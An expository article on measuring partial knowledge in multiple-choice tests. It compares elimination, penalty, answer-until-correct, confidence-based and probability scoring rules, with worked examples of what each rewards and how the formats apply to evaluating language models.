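# Measuring partial knowledge in language models with elimination and probability answers

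## What a single chosen answer leaves out

Partial-knowledge testing is a family of methods for finding out what someone knows about a multiple-choice question beyond the one option they would pick. Examinees may cross out the options that look wrong, for example, or assign a probability to every option. Psychometricians, researchers who study how well tests measure people, have worked on such methods since the early 1950s. More recently, AI researchers have tried them on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

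A multiple-choice question lists a few possible answers, of which one is correct and the rest are distractors, wrong options made plausible enough to catch a misunderstanding. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army adopted it for intelligence testing in 1917, and automatic scoring later spread it to schools, college admissions and driving-permit exams. It also became the standard way to compare language models. By Balepur and colleagues' count, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 were multiple-choice.

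Examiners usually mark multiple-choice questions by number-right scoring, which gives one point for the correct choice and none otherwise. Averaged over a test, this score is ordinary accuracy. The rule is easy to apply and understand, but it hides differences in what examinees know. Suppose A is the right answer to a question with options A to D. An examinee who knows nothing will guess A about one time in four and earn the same point as an expert. An examinee who correctly rules out C and D, hesitates between A and B, and picks B earns zero, the same as someone who guessed blindly and missed. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) point out in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* that the examiner cannot tell whether a wrong answer reflects a complete lack of information, and cannot tell whether a right answer reflects perfect knowledge.

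Asking many questions only partly makes up for what a single chosen answer leaves out. On 100 four-option questions, examinees could score 55 in very different ways. One might know 55 answers and hold firm false beliefs about the other 45. Another might know 40 and guess blindly on the other 60, getting 15 of them right on average. A third might know only 10 but narrow each of the other 90 to two options and guess between them, getting 45 right on average. Anyone deciding when to rely on these people would want to know how each reached that score.

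### States of knowledge

We can describe what an examinee knows by listing the options they can rule out. Lau, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness of Number Right Elimination Testing (NRET) Scoring Method for Multiple-Choice Items*, distinguish five states this way. They write "misconception" where other researchers write "misinformation". The table lists the states for a four-option question and the chance of earning a number-right point in each if the examinee guesses evenly among the remaining options.

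| State | What the respondent rules out | Chance of a point |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | All three distractors | 1 |
| Partial knowledge | One or two distractors | 1/3 or 1/2 |
| Ignorance | Nothing | 1/4 |
| Partial misinformation | The correct answer and one or two distractors | 0 |
| Full misinformation | The correct answer only | 0 |

A person who is sure of a single wrong option has rejected the correct answer and two distractors. That counts as only partial misinformation, because two of the three rejections were right. Full misinformation means being sure only that the correct answer is wrong. In both cases, the person eliminates a correct choice in the belief that it is incorrect, which is how Wilcox defines misinformation in *Estimating the Validity of a Multiple-Choice Test Item Having k Correct Alternatives*.

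Misinformation is worse than ignorance, partly because it is harder to correct. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, also compared six ways of answering and scoring and showed that misinformation always lowers the expected score below that of complete ignorance. Under number-right scoring, the expected score drops from 1/4 to 0. On any one question, though, an ignorant examinee will probably score zero too, and the examiner then can't tell ignorance from misinformation. Lau and colleagues argue that the difference matters a good deal at work, because errors caused by misconceptions can be disastrous in fields such as medicine and aerospace.

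How many of these states an examiner can tell apart depends on the answer format. In *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) count three distinguishable levels when students either choose one option or leave the question blank: full knowledge, no knowledge and misconception. When students cross out options instead, a question with n options can distinguish 2n − 1 levels, or seven with four options, because partial knowledge and partial misinformation each come in degrees.

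Partial knowledge is worth measuring because people who don't know an answer mostly don't seem to guess at random. Wilcox cites several studies in which examinees did not guess at random, and credits a 1956 paper by the psychologist Clyde Coombs with Milholland and Womer with what appears to be the first evidence of partial knowledge. The finding also undermines a popular correction to number-right scoring, which subtracts the points expected from lucky guesses. Poizner and colleagues note that a simple correction of this kind assumes blind guessing, so it goes wrong for examinees who have partial knowledge or misinformation.

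### The belief distribution

Eliminating options shows which ones a person rules out, but not how much they doubt each one. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) therefore defines a person's knowledge about a question as their degree of confidence in each possible answer. A belief distribution expresses these degrees of confidence as probabilities that sum to 1.

Suppose a hesitant respondent assigns probabilities of 0.5 to option A, 0.3 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.05 to D, while a near-certain respondent assigns 0.97 to A and 0.01 to each of the others. If they must choose one option, both choose A, and each gets a point if A is correct. If B is correct, both get zero, even though the hesitant respondent gave B a probability of 0.3 and the near-certain respondent gave it 0.01.

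Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, compare the single choice to a filter in the channel between student and teacher. A student can be in far more states of knowledge than there are options, so many states lead to the same response, and the teacher cannot tell which state produced it. With four options, a choice of A shows at most that the respondent thought no other option more likely, so the probability they gave A could be anything from 0.25 to 1.

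Shuford and Brown measure uncertainty by entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the options. For four options, it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 2 bits (no preference at all). The hesitant respondent's entropy is about 1.65 bits and the near-certain respondent's is about 0.24. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is correct, so somebody who puts 0.97 on a distractor also has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, and considers themselves just as well informed as somebody who puts 0.97 on the right answer. To separate knowledge from misinformation, the examiner needs both the distribution and the answer key.

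Two lines of work grew out of this. Coombs proposed in 1953 that examinees cross out every option they thought wrong, and the 1956 paper tested the idea. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1965 for collecting probabilities. Poizner and colleagues summarize his view as seeing no point in trying to separate knowledge from guessing, and wanting to find out the degree of knowledge instead. According to Massengill and Shuford, Masanao Toda in Japan, van Naerssen in Europe and Roby in the United States independently found scoring procedures in the same few years under which honest probabilities give the best expected result.

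### Response mode and scoring rule

Every test format has two parts that are easy to confuse. The response mode is what the respondent has to do, and the scoring rule is the formula that turns the response and the correct answer into points. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares several formats on language models, calls the combination a scoring scheme. For a language model, the prompt sets the response mode and the metric provides the scoring rule.

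The response format affects how much of a respondent's belief distribution an answer can show. If the hesitant respondent must choose one option, the answer is A. A ranking of A, B, C, D shows the order but not how far apart the probabilities are. In *A Subset Selection Technique for Scoring Items on a Multiple Choice Test*, Gibbons, Olkin and Sobel (1979) let the test taker choose any set of options that should contain the correct one, which here might be A and B. Crossing out C and D would convey the same information. Of these formats, only giving a probability for each of the four options conveys the full distribution.

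However, a wider response mode does not guarantee a more informative response. As Shuford and Brown write, "there is no biological law that a student's responses must reflect his probabilities". A student who wants points will take the scoring rule into account. If wrong answers lose enough points and blanks lose none, the hesitant respondent does best to leave the question blank, while the near-certain respondent still picks A. A change in the rule can therefore change a respondent's answer without changing their beliefs. With probability answers, a badly designed rule can even reward exaggeration.

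*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) reviews some fifty years of proposals and reports that most methods change the instructions, the response mode and the scoring rule. When such a method gives different results from number-right scoring, researchers need further work to find out which of the changes was responsible.

### How a language model answers

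A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Evaluators once had the model score each answer option separately. Balepur and colleagues report that this changed after Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that a prompt containing the question and all the options was easy to score and closer to how people take tests.

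With such a prompt, the model might assign the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04 as the next token, with the remaining 0.20 going to other openings such as "The". Dividing each letter's probability by the letters' total of 0.80 gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the same distribution as the hesitant respondent's. The software must then choose one token to write. If it always takes the most probable token, the answer is A every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about three in ten of the letters it writes will be B.

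Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the token probabilities mean, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including that reasoning. Once the reasoning has concluded "so the answer must be A", the letter A may well get a probability of 0.97 or more, even if the model would have given it 0.5 at the start. On another run, the reasoning might conclude B, and B would then get 0.97. Either run alone would suggest near-certainty, and the model's uncertainty would be visible only from the disagreement between runs.

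An evaluator can also ask the model to write the four probabilities in its answer. The model generates these numbers token by token, like any other text, and they need not match the token probabilities for the letters. Calling either set of numbers the model's "belief" is shorthand. Experiments are needed to show whether the two sets agree with each other or with what the model goes on to do.

### Calibration and discrimination

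When a respondent gives probabilities, we can check them against the results. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a respondent is well calibrated, answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the probabilities are too high or too low. Two invented respondents, P and Q, each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

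| Respondent | Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Q | 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.80 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Expected calibration error summarizes the last column in one number. The analyst groups answers by stated confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. P's error is 0, while Q's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19, which is poor.

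Yet Q's confidence is the more useful guide to which answers to trust. A randomly chosen right answer from Q has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. For P the figure is 50%, the same as chance. This figure, called the area under the ROC curve, measures discrimination. Q could also fix its calibration by writing 0.90 instead of 0.95 and 0.40 instead of 0.80, which would reduce its calibration error to zero without changing its discrimination. P's lack of discrimination has no such easy fix. The Brier score, the squared distance between stated probabilities and the outcome, combines calibration and discrimination. Yates's *External Correspondence* reviews ways of splitting the score into separate components.

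In its usual form, expected calibration error uses only the confidence in the chosen option. It would include the hesitant respondent's 0.5 on A but ignore the 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on the other options. A respondent could therefore have a calibration error of zero even if its ranking of the other three options were worthless.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a respondent is honest. P might have known 60 answers outright and guessed blindly at the other 40, which also gives 70 right on average, and still have written 0.70 every time. The calibration error would be zero, but the report would leave out nearly all the information. Q, meanwhile, might have reported every number honestly. The richer answer formats therefore raise two questions: whether a full distribution over the options is a better measure of what a person or model knows than a single choice, and whether it can show that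 the respondent is reporting its beliefs honestly.

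## What elimination and penalty rules reward

Because respondents adapt their answers to the scoring rule, an examiner needs to know what each rule rewards. We can find out by assuming we know a respondent's beliefs and working out which answer would give them the highest expected score. Massengill and Shuford did this for six scoring procedures in 1966.

For this calculation, we assume the respondent wants the highest expected score, which is their average score over many questions on which they hold the same beliefs. Such a respondent is risk-neutral, so they value a sure third of a point the same as a gamble that averages a third of a point. The example throughout is the hesitant respondent, who assigns probability 0.5 to option A, 0.3 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.05 to D. The number of options is k, so k is 4 here.

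Under number-right scoring, the baseline, the expected score is the probability that the chosen option is correct, so the hesitant respondent picks A and expects 0.5. A blank earns nothing and a blind guess earns 0.25 on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank.

### Negative marking

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a blank earns 0. A respondent whose best option has probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

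To correct for lucky guesses, most examiners set the penalty c at 1/(k − 1), which is 1/3 with four options. Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* that a random guesser on four-option questions gets about three answers wrong for every one right, so taking off one point for every three wrong answers cancels the expected gain from guessing.

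With this penalty, the threshold c/(1 + c) is exactly 1/k. The most probable of k options always has a probability of at least 1/k, so choosing it never gives a lower expected score than leaving the question blank. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) make the same point about formulas of this kind in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. The hesitant respondent answers A and expects 0.5 − 0.5/3, or a third of a point.

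For years, examinees were usually told not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that people who ignored this advice would outscore equally able people who followed it. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average, the examinee gets 5 right and 10 wrong, gaining 1⅔ points after the penalty for wrong answers. Most instructions now encourage guessing once an examinee can eliminate an option.

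If everyone follows that advice and answers every question, the examiner learns nothing new from the penalty. A person with R right answers out of N scores (kR − N)/(k − 1), which ranks people in the same order as accuracy does.

A larger penalty makes blanks informative. An examiner who wants answers only from people at least t sure can rearrange t = c/(1 + c) and set the penalty to c = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. At 75%, the hesitant respondent would expect to lose a point by answering A, so they leave the question blank. The near-certain respondent, who gives A a probability of 0.97, expects to gain 0.88 points and answers. A blank now shows that no option reaches 75%, but not which options the respondent was deciding between.

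Examiners can also reward blanks instead of punishing errors. Adding c to every score and dividing by 1 + c turns the penalty rule into one that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c/(1 + c) for a blank. The threshold for answering stays the same for a risk-neutral respondent. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two rules aren't equivalent for anyone who isn't risk-neutral, although examiners can modify them to restore equivalence under risk aversion.

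### The Coombs rule

Under the elimination rule named after Clyde Coombs, each distractor crossed out earns 1 point and crossing out the correct option loses k − 1 points. Points for different options simply add up, so the respondent can decide on each option separately. Crossing out an option with probability p earns, on average,

(1 − p) − (k − 1)p = 1 − kp.

This is positive exactly when p is below 1/k. For the hesitant respondent:

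| Option | Probability | Expected gain from crossing it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.4 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.8 |

The best response is to cross out C and D, for an expected 1.2 points out of a possible 3. Crossing out B as well would lower the expected score to 1.0. The examiner therefore learns that the respondent still considers B plausible, which a single choice would hide. Random elimination gains nothing on average, because every option has a probability of 1/k for someone with no knowledge.

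The response shows which options the examinee puts above an even share and which below, but not the order within either group or the size of the gaps. Someone with probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 would also cross out C and D, despite knowing almost nothing. Someone with 0.28 on A and 0.24 on each of the others would cross out B, C and D, just as an examinee certain of A would.

The usual instruction is to eliminate options believed to be wrong, but this rule rewards eliminating any option with a probability below 25%. Crossing out an option is therefore weaker evidence that the respondent believes it is wrong than the instruction suggests. A heavier penalty would bring the incentive closer to the instruction. If crossing out the correct option loses L points, the cutoff is 1/(1 + L), so with a penalty of 9 points, only options below 10% would be worth crossing out. The hesitant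 respondent would then cross out only D.

In subset selection, respondents mark the options they want to keep. Otoyo and Bush's *Addressing the shortcomings of traditional multiple-choice tests* gives the conventional scoring as k − 1 points for selecting the correct option, minus 1 point for each wrong option selected. This score always equals the one the Coombs rule gives for crossing out the remaining options. For example, with four options, selecting A and B earns 2 points if either is correct and loses 2 if neither is, and so does crossing out C and D under the Coombs rule.

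Otoyo and Bush point out that this scoring rewards partial knowledge generously. A chess player who narrows four moves down to two gets 2 marks out of 3, or 0.67. Guessing between those two moves would average 0.5 under number-right scoring and 0.33 under standard negative marking.

### The Arnold and Arnold rule

Arnold and Arnold's rule gives less credit for partial knowledge. As Vanderoost and colleagues write it, a respondent who crosses out x distractors on a question with k options and keeps the correct option scores x/((k − x)(k − 1)). A respondent who crosses out the correct option loses 1/(k − 1), whatever else they cross out. For questions with four options, *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams* (De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues, 2016) gives scores of 1, 1/3 and 1/9 for eliminating three, two and one of the distractors, and −1/3 for eliminating the correct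 option.

To find the best response, let m be the number of options kept and P their total probability. Since x = k − m, the expected score is

[P(k − m)/m − (1 − P)]/(k − 1) = (k × P/m − 1)/(k − 1).

P/m is the average probability of the options kept, so the expected score increases with that average. For someone with no knowledge, the average is always 1/k and the expected score is zero, as Arnold and Arnold intended. Anyone else gets the highest average by keeping only the option they consider most probable.

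| Options the hesitant respondent keeps | Average probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| A and B | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| A, B and C | 0.317 | 0.089 |
| All four | 0.250 | 0 |

A risk-neutral respondent therefore crosses out everything except A, which conveys the same information as choosing A. Partial knowledge shows up only if two or more options tie as the most likely, and even then keeping all of them earns no higher expected score than keeping one.

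Vanderoost and colleagues say that students who honestly report partial knowledge receive the score they would expect from guessing, "assuming equal doubt between the remaining alternatives". This is correct under that assumption, since a student split evenly between A and B loses nothing by keeping both. But the hesitant respondent, who leans towards A, gives up 0.133 points, or 40% of the expected score, by doing so.

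Otoyo and Bush tested a version of subset selection that has the same property and never deducts marks. Selecting m options earns 1/m if the correct one is among them and 0 otherwise, and selecting none counts as selecting all. They compare it to splitting a bet equally between options. The expected score is P/m, again the average probability of the options kept. Multiplying this score by k, subtracting 1 and dividing by k − 1 gives the Arnold and Arnold score.

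Other rules give random guessing an expected score of zero without pushing respondents all the way to a single option. *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice* (Danvy and Rasmussen, 2016) discusses one that Frandsen and Schwartzbach derived from a list of axioms. Selecting m of the k options earns log(k/m) if the correct one is included and loses m/(k − m) × log(k/m) if it isn't. In base 2, the hesitant respondent expects 0.67 from selecting A alone and 0.60 from selecting A and B, so A alone scores slightly higher on average.

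If A has a probability of 0.5, B's would have to exceed 1/3 before selecting both became the better choice. The threshold for B is only 1/4 under the Coombs rule, while under Arnold and Arnold B would have to match A. Random guessing has an expected score of zero under all three rules, but they differ a good deal in how much doubt they elicit.

The two rules also penalize misinformation differently. Arnold and Arnold's rule takes off the same third of a point from everyone who eliminates the correct option. On a scale where the top score is 1, the Coombs rule takes off 1/3 from someone who eliminates everything except one wrong option, and a full point from someone who eliminates only the correct one. Frary's 1980 analysis of six methods found that some penalize all misinformation equally, while others vary the penalty with the number of distractors that remain when the correct answer is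 eliminated.

### What aversion to losses changes

People who dislike losing points can still reveal partial knowledge under the Arnold and Arnold rule. Suppose someone thinks A has a 50% chance of being correct and B has a 30% chance. Crossing out everything but A gives them even chances of gaining 1 point or losing 1/3. Keeping both A and B gives them an 80% chance of gaining 1/3 and a 20% chance of losing 1/3, which has a lower average score but less risk.

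De Laet and colleagues model this with prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people judge outcomes as gains and losses and may weigh the two differently. In a simplified version, a respondent counts each point lost as heavily as λ points gained, so that λ = 1 is risk-neutral. The hesitant respondent's best response under the Arnold and Arnold rule then depends on λ:

| Weight on losses (λ) | Best response |
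|---|---|
| Below 2.33 | Keep A |
| 2.33 to 3.22 | Keep A and B |
| 3.22 to 6.33 | Keep A, B and C |
| Above 6.33 | Leave the question blank |

One set of beliefs can produce four different answers. When a student hasn't eliminated two of the options, an examiner can't tell whether the student was evenly split between them or clearly preferred one but didn't want to risk eliminating the other. Under standard negative marking, a respondent with these same beliefs would answer A for λ up to 3 and leave the question blank for higher values.

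De Laet and colleagues found in their simulations that the two rules give very similar expected scores. The scores differ only in a small region where students would choose to show doubt, and elimination reduces the effect of risk aversion there. Wu, De Laet and Janssen (2018), in *Elimination scoring versus correction for guessing*, present elimination as a way to credit levels of knowledge that an ordinary penalty ignores.

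The wording of a rule can matter as much as its arithmetic. Otoyo and Bush's version has no negative marks, so a respondent who is averse only to losses picks only A, even though the two rules are equivalent for a risk-neutral respondent. Someone who dislikes uncertain outcomes more generally could still select both A and B. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002) asked people how certain they would need to be before answering in hypothetical tests, and their results were consistent with such framing effects.

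### Elimination without a penalty

One simple variant gives credit for the share of distractors crossed out, but gives zero if the correct option is crossed out. *Check The Scoreboard* uses this rule as one of its ways of scoring language models. On a question with k options, crossing out x of them earns P × x/(k − 1) on average, where P is the total probability of the options kept.

| Options crossed out | Expected score, total ignorance | Expected score, hesitant respondent |
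|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Two | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Three | 0.250 | 0.500 |

A respondent who knows nothing can cross out any two options and expect a third of the maximum score. Guessing under number-right scoring would earn them only a quarter, so the rule rewards guessing even though it was meant to measure partial knowledge.

With four options, every respondent does well to cross out at least two. The two most probable options always hold at least half the total probability, so crossing out the other two scores at least 1/3 on average, while crossing out one can never score more than 1/3. Only the decision to cross out a third option depends on what the respondent believes. Doing so raises the expected score when the top option is more than twice as probable as the runner-up. The hesitant respondent gives the top option a probability of 0.5 and B a probability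 of 0.3, and so should keep B, because 0.5 is less than twice 0.3.

The hesitant respondent and the ignorant one therefore both cross out two options, so a single response doesn't distinguish them. Over many questions their scores will differ, because the hesitant respondent crosses out the correct option less often.

*Check The Scoreboard* also includes elimination with a penalty, which gives 1/(k − 1) for each distractor eliminated and −1 for eliminating the correct option. This is the Coombs rule divided by k − 1, and a respondent who knows nothing has an expected score of zero under it. The paper traces the versions with and without the penalty to the 1956 article by Coombs and colleagues, so a result described only as an "elimination score" could come from either. Someone who is slightly unsure about everything might cross out one option or three with the penalty, but should cross out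 two without it.

### Answering until correct

In answer-until-correct testing, respondents keep selecting options until they find the right one (Slepkov and Godfrey, 2019, *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting*). *Check The Scoreboard* gives a score of (r − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the total number of options and r is the number still available when the respondent picks the correct one. With four options, a correct answer on the first, second, third or fourth attempt earns 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0.

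The best strategy is to try the options in order from most to least probable. If a respondent tries a less probable option just before a more probable one, swapping the two raises the expected score by a third of the difference in their probabilities. The hesitant respondent tries A, B, C and then D, and expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.75 points.

Random answering averages 0.5 when attempts are unlimited, which makes raw scores look high compared with those from other methods. If the examiner allows only two attempts, random answering averages about 0.42.

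Aversion to losses or risk does not change this strategy. Trying likelier options earlier raises the chance of reaching any given high mark, so the same order is best for anyone who prefers more points to fewer. The best order would also be the same under any other marks that fall with each attempt.

But the examiner sees that order only as far as the correct option. If A is correct, the question ends after one attempt, and the examiner learns nothing about how the person ranked B, C and D. If C is correct, the attempts reveal the whole order. The format therefore reveals more about people's doubts when their first choice is wrong.

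Later attempts may not show what the respondent believed at the start. After learning that A is wrong, the hesitant respondent can rescale the remaining probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves their order unchanged. But the feedback may also prompt someone to reread the question or notice a mistake in their reasoning, and their second choice would then reflect what they worked out afterward.

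### Confidence-based marking

In the methods so far, respondents indicate which options they would keep, reject or try next. In confidence-based marking, also called certainty-based marking, they choose one option and say how sure they are of it. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports on 17 medical exams at University College London in which students chose one of three certainty levels. The expected score at each level can be calculated from p, the probability that the chosen option is correct.

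| Level | If right | If wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected score when p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 do so when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 0.8. A respondent therefore maximizes their expected score by using level 1 below 67%, level 2 from 67% to 80%, and level 3 above 80%. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for the online course platform Moodle, lists these ranges for students and avoids defining the levels by words such as "sure", which people understand differently.

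In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, Gardner-Medwin calls the scheme proper because students can't expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence. Each answer only reveals a range of probabilities, though. The London exams used true/false questions, where the favoured answer always has a probability of at least 50% and level 1 covers the range from 50% to 67%. With four options, level 1 covers 25% to 67%, so the hesitant respondent and someone guessing blindly both pick A at level 1.

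A continuous scale avoids these broad ranges, but some ways of assigning points reward respondents for misstating their confidence. Suppose an answer given with confidence x earns x points if right and loses x if wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is x(2p − 1), which rises with x whenever p is above 0.5. To maximize it, a respondent who is 51% sure should claim complete certainty, while one who is 49% sure should claim as little confidence as the format allows. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, point out that the 1997 comparative study of partial-knowledge measures used a rule of this kind.

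Karlsson and Lunander keep the reward of x and look for a penalty that makes honesty pay. If f(x) is the score for a wrong answer, the expected score is px + (1 − p)f(x). For this to peak at x = p, the slope of f must be −x/(1 − x). Integrating gives

f(x) = x + ln(1 − x) + C,

and they choose the constant C so that an ignorant respondent who honestly reports 1/k expects zero. With four options, C is about −0.05. The hesitant respondent expects 0.13 points by reporting 0.5, but only 0.08 by reporting 0.25, and −0.03 by reporting 0.8. The formula would give an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, so Karlsson and Lunander set that penalty at 5 points.

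An honest report now gives the probability of A to the nearest hundredth. The remaining 0.5 could still be split among B, C and D in any way that leaves none of them more likely than A.

### Best responses and real respondents

The table sets out the best response under each rule for a risk-neutral respondent, and what an examiner could infer from it.

| Rule | Best response | Hesitant respondent's answer | Information revealed |
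|---|---|---|---|
| Number-right | Choose the most probable option | A | Top option |
| Negative marking, standard penalty | The same; never leave a blank | A | Top option |
| Negative marking, penalty t/(1 − t) | Answer only if the top probability exceeds t | A if t is below 0.5, otherwise blank | Whether any option exceeds t, and which is top if the respondent answers |
| Coombs; subset selection with deductions | Cross out every option below 1/k | Cross out C and D | Which options are above and below an even share |
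| Arnold and Arnold; subset selection without deductions | Keep only the top option | Cross out B, C and D | Top option, or sometimes a tie |
| All-or-nothing elimination, four options | Cross out two; cross out a third if the top option is more than twice as probable as the next | Cross out C and D | Top two options, or a top option well ahead of the second |
| Answer until correct | Try options from most to least probable | A, B, C, D until correct | Order of the options as far as the correct one |
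| Confidence-based marking, three levels | Choose the top option, with level changes at 2/3 and 0.8 | A at level 1 | Top option and a range for its probability |
| Continuous confidence | Choose the top option and report its probability | A at 0.50 | Top option and its probability |

None of these rules can distinguish the hesitant respondent from someone with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.11 and 0.09, because both would give the same answers under every rule. No single format provides all the information that the others do. The Coombs rule shows that the respondent hasn't ruled out B, but not that they think A is more likely. Continuous confidence gives the exact probability they assign to A, but no information about B.

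Reading the table from right to left to infer a belief from a response also requires assuming that the respondent knows the rule, works out the best response and cares only about the average score. A student might instead take the elimination instructions literally and cross out only options they consider less than 10% likely. In the running example, they would cross out D and leave C. An examiner assuming the Coombs cutoff would wrongly conclude that the student gave C a probability of at least 25%.

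A student's best response can also depend on goals beyond the single question. A student who needs two more points to pass may sensibly take a gamble that lowers their expected score, while one who has already passed may turn down a gamble that would raise it. Incentives for honesty also don't guarantee honest reports. *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* (Wu, Vanerum and colleagues, 2021) estimates that students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong.

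Language models add a further difficulty because the scoring rule is only text in the prompt and may never be applied to their answers. A model might calculate the cutoff, imitate how people usually answer such questions, or answer without using the points at all. If it crosses out two options under the all-or-nothing rule, it may have narrowed the answer down to two candidates, or it may have no information about the answer and have calculated that two is the best number to cross out.

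## What probability answers reward

In 1965, de Finetti argued that partial knowledge exists and that detecting it is necessary and feasible. He proposed asking examinees directly for their whole belief distribution, which none of the answer formats described so far reveals for a hesitant respondent. Examinees divide a total probability of 1 among the options, and the examiner scores the numbers they write down.

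Probability answers can separate states of knowledge that look the same when people choose one option. Massengill and Shuford found that writers on testing used "guessing" in three senses: answering without being sure, answering when all the options seem equally likely, and answering when the chosen option ties with at least one other. On a question with four options, someone who finds them all equally likely would write 0.25 for each, while someone undecided between two might write 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. None of the choice and elimination formats that Massengill and Shuford analysed could reliably reveal a tie like that.

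The numbers are useful only if respondents write down what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy clearly stated the general condition in 1956. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

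### Why the simplest rule fails

The simplest rule gives points equal to the probability placed on the correct option. If a respondent believes each option has probability p and reports q, the expected score is the sum of p × q over the options. The hesitant respondent expects 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365 points from reporting honestly, but 0.5 from claiming to be certain of A.

Moving 0.01 of probability from B to A gains 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.002 points on average. The gain is the same however much the respondent has already moved, so they do best to put all the probability on A. The examiner then learns only which of the four options the respondent thinks most likely, as with number-right scoring. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that this linear rule is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

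An examiner could instead award a point whenever the option given the highest probability is correct. The hesitant respondent would then expect 0.5 points whether they reported honestly or claimed certainty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the equivalent rule for yes/no forecasts as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which means that an honest report gets the best expected score but a dishonest one can match it.

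### The Brier score

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

B = Σ(qⱼ − oⱼ)².

Scores range from 0 to 2, and lower is better. If B is the correct option, an honest, hesitant respondent scores 0.5² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.765. The near-certain respondent, who gave A 0.97 and B 0.01, scores 1.92.

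To prove that the rule is strictly proper, expand the squares. If option i is correct, the score is 1 − 2qᵢ + Σqⱼ². Averaging over the respondent's beliefs gives

1 − 2Σpⱼqⱼ + Σqⱼ² = (1 − Σpⱼ²) + Σ(qⱼ − pⱼ)².

The first bracket depends only on the respondent's beliefs, so the report cannot change it. The last sum is zero if the report matches those beliefs and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

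The hesitant respondent's expected Brier score is 1 − 0.365 = 0.635. Claiming certainty in A scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for a worse average of 1.0. *Scoring Rules*, an online guide to forecasting, describes the Brier score as a fix for the linear rule. With the sign reversed, the score is 2qᵢ − 1 − Σqⱼ², which still rewards probability on the correct option but subtracts a penalty that grows as the probabilities become more concentrated.

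### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The logarithmic score, written as a penalty in bits, is log₂(1/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the probability given to the correct option. Someone who reports honestly expects a penalty equal to the entropy of their beliefs, which is 1.65 bits for the hesitant respondent. Any other report increases the expected penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σpⱼ log₂(pⱼ/qⱼ), which is always positive when the report differs from the beliefs.

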